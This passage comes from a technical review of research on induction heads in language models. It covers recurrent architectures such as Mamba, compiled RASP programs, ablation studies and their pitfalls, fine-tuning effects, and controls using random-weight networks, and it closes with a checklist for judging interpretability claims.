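Each Mamba layer begins with a short convolution. Mamba learned the task when this convolution covered two or more tokens, but failed when it covered only one or was removed. Interventions inside the layer confirmed that the convolution carries information about the letter forward and that the state-space part then does the retrieval. Only one trained model carried the information exactly to the partner's position, so the match with a standard induction circuit is loose. Arora and colleagues still conclude that Mamba performs induction, with both steps inside a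 single layer.

*Physics of Language Models* also supports this. Allen-Zhu found that the newer Mamba2 gets most of its advantage from its short convolution and drops to the level of plain linear attention without it. But a convolution isn't enough by itself, since Hyena has one and did poorly on the pairs.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) proves that one layer of a simplified Mamba-2, with a convolution over two tokens, can solve this kind of task with a probability that depends on the size of its memory. How the layer is divided into M heads also matters. One arrangement acts like a single head with a memory M times as large, while another acts like a single head with only 1/M of the width. These results concern what some setting of the weights can achieve, so, like the constructions for Transformers, they don't show that training will find that setting.

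*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba's internal states are very similar at matching points of a repeated sequence, and that induction needs a longer context to emerge than it does in Transformers. Similar states are weaker evidence than interventions because they suggest that the model represents the repetition, but not that it uses that information to predict the next token.

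### Where recurrent models fall short

Learning the function isn't the same as performing it reliably. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu gave models five statements of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", scattered through unrelated text, and asked for the first person's year. This is close to induction, except that the model has to match a full name and skip a few words. The 8-billion-parameter models did as follows, with "recurrent" covering Mamba2 and two kinds of linear attention:

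| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Best recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% (with Canon layers) | 50.2% |

The smaller recurrent models were already unreliable at 500 tokens, where one fell to 72.5%. Yet the recurrent models matched or beat the standard Transformers on most of the usual benchmarks, which mainly test knowledge stored in the weights. Tests that involve finding one odd sentence in a long text also didn't reveal the weakness, probably because such a sentence stands out.

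The fixed-size memory can easily hold five names and years, and Allen-Zhu thinks the difficulty is in learning what to keep. The question that determines which pair is needed comes last, so a recurrent model has to preserve all the pairs while it processes thousands of other tokens. A Transformer keeps a key and a value for every token, so it can look up the right pair after the question appears. The recurrent models improved with size, and much longer training or better data might close the gap at these lengths.

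Hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with some attention layers, are common, and their designers usually justify them as a balance between quality and efficiency. Allen-Zhu suggests a division of labour in which recurrent layers handle stored knowledge and very short contexts, while attention retrieves information from further back. He predicts that hybrids will still need some attention, but hasn't yet run the experiment that would test this.

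A pointer can also fill part of that role. Godey and Artzi added their copy head to a purely recurrent model based on Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate form of linear attention. On text unlike its training data, the combined model predicted better than a standard hybrid with one attention layer for every three recurrent ones, and it used several times less memory.

### The same function, different circuits

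These experiments support the conclusion that models learn induction because it helps them predict their training data. Attention, Based and Mamba all learned to retrieve the partner of a repeated letter because doing so improved their predictions in training, just as continuing a repeated name improves predictions of ordinary text. The fact that a language model performs induction therefore does not prove that attention is especially suited to it.

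The other conclusion is that the architecture determines which circuits are available and what they require. The evidence for this is just as strong, because all the models in the letter task trained on the same 100,032 examples and H3 still learned almost nothing. Where a circuit did form, the models differed in how much depth and width it needed and how far back it could reach reliably. The letter task rewarded only retrieval, so it pushed the models to learn retrieval far more strongly than ordinary text does, and a design that still fails has a real handicap. However, these were small models with a fixed amount of training, so the failures don't prove that H3 or Hyena could never learn the task.

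The data can also affect which circuit a given architecture learns. Arora and colleagues devised a second retrieval task, in which a grammar generates the text and related tokens need not be adjacent. Mamba solved this task the same way it had solved the letter task when it had its convolutions. A version without convolutions, which had failed completely on the letter task, learned a two-layer induction circuit much like a Transformer's.

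## What can be claimed about a mechanism that was learned

Godey and Artzi can say exactly what their Copy-Paste head does with the positions it selects, because they wrote that rule before training any model. Researchers describe an induction head only after finding it in a trained model, so their description is a hypothesis about that model's weights. If the head behaves differently from the description, the description is wrong, whereas a designed part that departs from its specification is faulty.

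### Transformers with a known program

A few Transformers do come with a specification for every weight. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into Transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a Transformer. Its "select" operation marks the positions that an attention head attends to, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions.

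If no position can look ahead, induction takes three lines of RASP:

```
previous   = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
match      = select(previous, tokens, ==)
prediction = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

For each position, the first line fetches the token before it. The second marks every position whose fetched token equals the current token, and the third retrieves the token at the marked position. In "A B C A B", the current token is the final B. Only the third position comes right after a B, so the program returns C. The program library in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) includes a function called "induct" that mirrors induction heads.

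The usual description of an induction head doesn't specify what happens if B occurred twice before with different successors. Anyone writing the program has to decide this. The last line as written mixes the two successors, and a programmer who wanted only the latest one would have to add a line. With a learned head, someone has to measure which successor it uses.

Even a little training can stop a compiled model's program from describing it accurately. Lindner and colleagues took a compiled model that sorts numbers, froze its weights, and trained a single matrix to compress its residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The compiled model gives each possible target position its own dimension, while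 the compressed one seems to store the position as a single number. Correct answers therefore didn't show that the model still worked as its program described.

A model that learns to sort from scratch can differ much more from what a programmer would write. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trained models in a restricted form that converts directly into readable code. A person can write a RASP sorting program that needs two layers and one attention head, but the best trained models used three layers and eight heads. One trained program sorted using a collection of heuristics. For example, one of its heads attended to a 1 at early positions and a 4 at later ones.

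Compiled models are mainly useful for testing methods for finding circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still uses them as cases with a known interpretation. But the weights of compiled models are unrealistic because most are zero, so in *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new models to carry out the same circuits with more ordinary weights. During training they swapped internal values between inputs and penalised the model whenever a component outside the intended circuit affected the answer. Edge attribution patching, a popular method, did poorly on the resulting benchmark. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of cutting each connection instead of actually cutting it.

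Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar, since a method can pass them and still fail on a language model. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no known established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real Transformer.

Researchers can sometimes extract a program from a trained model. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite the whole model as a RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part that is sufficient. This often gave simple programs for small Transformers that had learned to handle longer inputs than they were trained on. For an induction head in a large language model, researchers still have to propose a description and test it.

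### "This head is an induction head"

A high prefix-matching score shows that a head attends to the right token in repeated random text. It doesn't show how the head finds that token, since a head using pointer arithmetic would score just as well. The score alone doesn't establish a head's importance either, as *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* points out, so researchers test importance by switching heads off.

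Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from small models more than 50,000 times, at many points in training. In models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing most other heads, one at a time, seemed to increase it. They measured in-context learning as the improvement in loss from the 50th to the 500th token, which can grow when a model loses its ordinary way of predicting a token, because the context then makes more difference.

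They had no ablations for their large models. Larger models have more heads to test, and each test costs more, so the total cost grows faster than the size of the model. By their estimate, testing every head in a model with a thousand times as many parameters takes about ten thousand times as much computation. Their own grading of the evidence reflects this gap:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
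|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Yin and Steinhardt later used ablations to compare induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a representation of the task that the prompt demonstrates. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled examples. If the correct answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

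Only a few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in seven of the 12 models none did. Still, in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads, and the typical induction head had a higher function-vector score than at least 90%. Because of this overlap, an ablation study can overstate how much a model relies on induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, the models got worse at tasks demonstrated by examples. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did little more harm than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage.

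The results were different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gain more than removing function-vector heads did. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use "in-context learning" to mean different things.

In the smallest models, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either type of head affected this gain no more than removing random heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues found strong effects in their small models. The studies used different models and removed heads in different ways, so it is hard to say which difference explains the remaining conflict.

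*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated these ablations on three models built to the same 3-billion-parameter design. One was an ordinary Transformer, one gained layers during training, and one was looped, meaning it ran the same block of eight layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for tasks demonstrated by examples, but less for the gain between early and late tokens.

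The looped model best shows that heads with similar prefix-matching scores can differ in importance. Its top induction heads ended training with about the same average score as the ordinary model's. But when the experimenters removed a large enough share of the heads, the looped model's performance fell more than the ordinary model's on both measures.

Ablation has problems of its own, especially when researchers remove one head at a time. It can make a head look useless when other heads do the same job, as in the small network of Singh and colleagues. It can also make a head look more important than it is. Fedorchenko and Alumäe found two heads in Llama 3.2-3B whose outputs partly cancel. Cutting one of them off from the speech raised the word error rate from about 3.5% to around 50%, mostly because the other head's output was left uncancelled. Cutting off both gave a rate of only 4% to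 7%.

The result also depends on what researchers substitute for a removed head's output, which can be zero, the head's average output, or its output on other text. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that this choice can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

### "Induction heads cause in-context learning"

The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning could mean that a trained model uses them to learn from its prompt, or that the model acquired this ability because they formed. Ablating the heads in a finished model tests only whether it uses them now. The model may no longer need them even if it could not have acquired the ability without them. Xu's early induction heads in Pythia are a possible example, since removing them hurt performance soon after they formed but not by the end of training.

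To test what caused the ability to develop, researchers have to make the heads form earlier or later in training, or prevent them from forming, and see whether the ability changes too. The smeared-keys experiment did this, as did the Hapax experiment of Şahin and colleagues, which removed the reward for copying. Together they support the causal claim for copying and for the gain in predicting later tokens, although smeared keys also help any other mechanism that needs information about the previous token. The claim is much weaker for learning a task from examples, because the Hapax model did that about as well as a normally trained one.

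Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Induction heads might then matter for such tasks during training, which would explain why ablating them afterward has so little effect. This hypothesis doesn't explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

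They also consider the possibility that these heads still perform induction but combine it with some other mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention is divided among several functions. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does great damage, which counts against this explanation.

Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Şahin and colleagues ran a similar experiment, and their results are evidence against the idea that a full set of induction heads is a necessary stage. But some prefix matching survived, so a few induction heads may still be necessary.

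### "Transformers have induction heads"

"Transformers have induction heads" is shorthand for the generalisation that language models with at least two attention layers nearly always develop induction heads when they train on enough ordinary text. Taken literally, the statement is false of every untrained Transformer and of every standard one with a single attention layer. The evidence for the generalisation is very good. Olsson and colleagues found the heads in every model they trained with more than one layer, and Yin and Steinhardt found similar induction scores across model sizes in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families.

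Interpretability researchers often call such findings evidence of universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Induction heads are one of the best examples of universality, but the evidence supports only a modest version of the hypothesis. Yin and Steinhardt think their results challenge stronger versions, because the relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads changed with model size. In their smallest model, the two types mattered about equally for tasks demonstrated by examples.

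The number of induction heads also varies. *Through the Bottleneck*, by S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), reports five among the 192 heads of a 114-million-parameter model, while *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* counts at least 24 among the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. The studies measured heads differently, which may explain part of the difference.

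#### Different layers

All five heads that S and colleagues found were in layer 12 of a 24-layer model. This model uses latent attention, a design from DeepSeek that saves memory by computing the keys and values of all heads in a layer from one shared, compressed vector. S and colleagues suggest that this shared vector makes it more efficient for induction heads to form in the same layer. They note that induction heads are usually spread over several layers in ordinary Transformers.

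The explanation is plausible but untested, because they trained only one model and had no ordinary Transformer to compare it with. They also fine-tuned the model on children's stories and then measured its heads on such stories rather than on repeated random tokens. The highest of the five scores was 0.25, below the 0.3 cut-off that Fittschen and colleagues use, although scores from such different texts are not really comparable. Induction heads can also cluster in one layer without latent attention. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) studied such a group in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

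#### Different strategies

Saanum and Schulz gave that model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Every token in the later repetitions then had several earlier copies, and the heads differed in which one they used:

| Head in layer 15 | Where it mostly attended |
|---|---|
| 1 | The latest repetition |
| 4 | All repetitions about equally |
| 6 | The first repetition |
| 7 | All repetitions, including tokens near the right one |

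Scrambling the word order of the third repetition almost stopped heads 4 and 7 from attending to it. In another test, three differently scrambled versions of the phrase appeared three times each in mixed order. Most of the heads attended more to the successor from the matching version. Head 7 attended evenly to all versions at first and then settled on the correct one.

Saanum and Schulz suggest that the heads may respond to some kind of prediction error, but a simpler explanation covers much of the behaviour. A head that matches several preceding tokens instead of one will tend to ignore a scrambled phrase, which has the same words but few of the same word sequences. Their evidence is attention patterns from one model, so it doesn't show how much each strategy matters for the model's predictions. It does show that "attends to the token after an earlier copy" is an incomplete description.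 The RASP program would need different lines for heads 1, 4 and 6.

This variety also makes it risky to speak of "the" induction circuit in a model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that circuit-finding methods usually return a single circuit for each behaviour, and that researchers increasingly question the assumption that only one exists.

#### After fine-tuning

Most models people use have been fine-tuned, or trained further on narrower data, and this doesn't seem to remove induction heads. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* fine-tuned GPT-2 Small separately on six datasets and found 24 induction heads in five of the resulting models and 26 in the other. It also cites a study in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for keeping track of objects instead of building a new one.

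Whether the fine-tuned model needs its induction heads depends on the task. The study compared them with the heads that mattered most for each task and reported Jaccard overlaps of between 0% and 16.7% across four models. These percentages are hard to interpret because the two sets differ so much in size. For GPT-2 on a question-answering dataset, an overlap of 16.7% means 19 of the 24 induction heads were among the 109 important heads. This is close to chance, because 109 heads are three quarters of the model's heads, and 24 heads picked at random would include about 18 of them. On a sentiment dataset, only 2 of the 24 were among the 80 important heads, compared with about 13 expected by chance. That model kept its induction heads but apparently made little use of them for judging sentiment.

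The study identified the important heads using edge attribution patching, the method that did poorly on InterpBench, but it checked the selected connections by intervening on them, which harmed performance far more than intervening on random ones. It found that the layers whose attention changed most in fine-tuning were often not the layers that mattered most. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to find the heads it relies on.

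### "The head is for copying"

Induction heads copy random tokens by definition, but on real text some of them do more. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helped translate between English, French and German. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. As the model went through a sentence in one language, the head attended to the word that should come next in an earlier version of that sentence in another language.

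Another head matched lines by category. Olsson and colleagues gave the model lines that each followed one of four templates, such as a month and an animal, with a number labelling the template. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line "April fish", which has the same template, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions. Olsson and colleagues present these heads as anecdotes that make a broader role plausible.

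Speech recognition is a clearer case, because Fedorchenko and Alumäe intervened on the heads and showed that transcription depends on them. Transcription can't be why the heads formed, since the language models had trained only on text and stayed frozen while a small added network learned to convert speech into vectors they could take as input.

What a head is "for" can mean what it does now or why it is there. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra (2023) warns against inferring a feature's origin from its current function. Europeans once believed that a nesting bird was honoured to feed a cuckoo's chick, and only the study of evolution showed that the bird was being deceived. Saphra argues that researchers who look only at a finished network risk telling the same sort of pleasing story. A feature may be a leftover from an earlier stage of training, like the human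 tailbone, or a side effect that never had a use.

Checkpoints show that many function-vector heads had much higher induction scores earlier in training than at the end. Their final scores are still well above average, which on its own would suggest that they use induction to do their job. The decline makes it at least as likely that the remaining induction is left over from earlier in training.

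Saphra gives an example from work on text classifiers. Classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds fell into groups that generalised in different ways. The researchers suspected that some runs had become trapped in a worse solution, but those runs might simply have been slower, and only intermediate checkpoints could show which explanation was right. Models near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it as training went on, though some others moved to the better group.

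The opposing view is that researchers can explain a trained network without studying how it was trained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. They want explanations to describe causal mechanisms in the model and to be open to refutation, and neither requirement involves the model's training history.

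The hand-written circuit of Fittschen and colleagues supports this view. Its heads performed prefix matching before the first training step, so anyone can explain how they find the right token without referring to training. If training had produced exactly the same weights, the heads would exist because matching tokens lowered the loss, not because researchers put them there, but no one could tell which by inspecting the finished weights.

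Both sides are therefore right about different claims. The finished weights are enough to establish what a head computes and what the model uses it for, but a claim about why the head exists needs evidence from training. Saphra accepts much of this in the essay, agreeing that simple claims about a finished model need no training history. Saphra also insists that causal claims require interventions, because watching training is not enough, and recommends repeating any analysis of a trained model at several earlier checkpoints.

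The evidence from training is unusually good for induction heads. When researchers removed the reward for predicting repeated text, most of the heads failed to form. This justifies the claim that training on text produces induction heads because continuing repetitions improves prediction. But we can't claim this of every head with a high score, because most of the top-scoring heads in the Hapax model suppressed the token they attended to.

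### The same test on an untrained network

Some methods find apparently meaningful structure in networks that have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) showed this for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal vectors into simpler features. Researchers usually have a language model write a short explanation of each feature, such as "words about the sea", then test how well the explanation predicts which tokens activate the feature.

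Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, explanations of features from the random version scored about as well as those from the trained one. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models. The scores fell to nearly chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the input had no consistent structure.

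A likely reason is that text is already highly structured, and a random network preserves much of that structure. A feature that responds only to the word "sea" is easy to explain and can be found in a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

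*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a smaller example. It describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier could use the resulting vectors to predict, with better than chance accuracy, whether a review was positive or negative. Someone who ran this test only on a trained BERT might have concluded that training had taught the model about sentiment.

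If a method finds as much structure in untrained weights as in trained ones, its results are not evidence that training produced that structure. Prefix matching easily passes this control because untrained models score no better than chance.

The choice of random network also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues tried both the original starting weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The network with the new weights resembled the trained model more closely, probably because training changes the scale of the weights. It is therefore the stricter comparison, and a careful study would include both.

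### A checklist

Barez and colleagues describe a growing demand for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could refute. These questions help to judge whether a claim about an induction head meets that standard:

- Which model and checkpoint is the claim about, and has anyone repeated the measurement with other seeds, sizes or architectures?
- Did the researchers measure the head on repeated random tokens? How long were the sequences, and what was the cut-off?
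- Is there evidence of what the head writes, as well as where it attends?
- If they switched heads off, what did they put in place of the missing output? Did they compare the result with random heads from the same layers, and did they test heads both singly and in groups?
- Does "in-context learning" mean better prediction late in a text, or learning a task from examples?
- If the claim is about why an ability developed, did anyone intervene during training?
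- If it is about what the head is for, does the evidence concern its present use or the reason it formed?
- Does the same method give a different result on a network with random weights?
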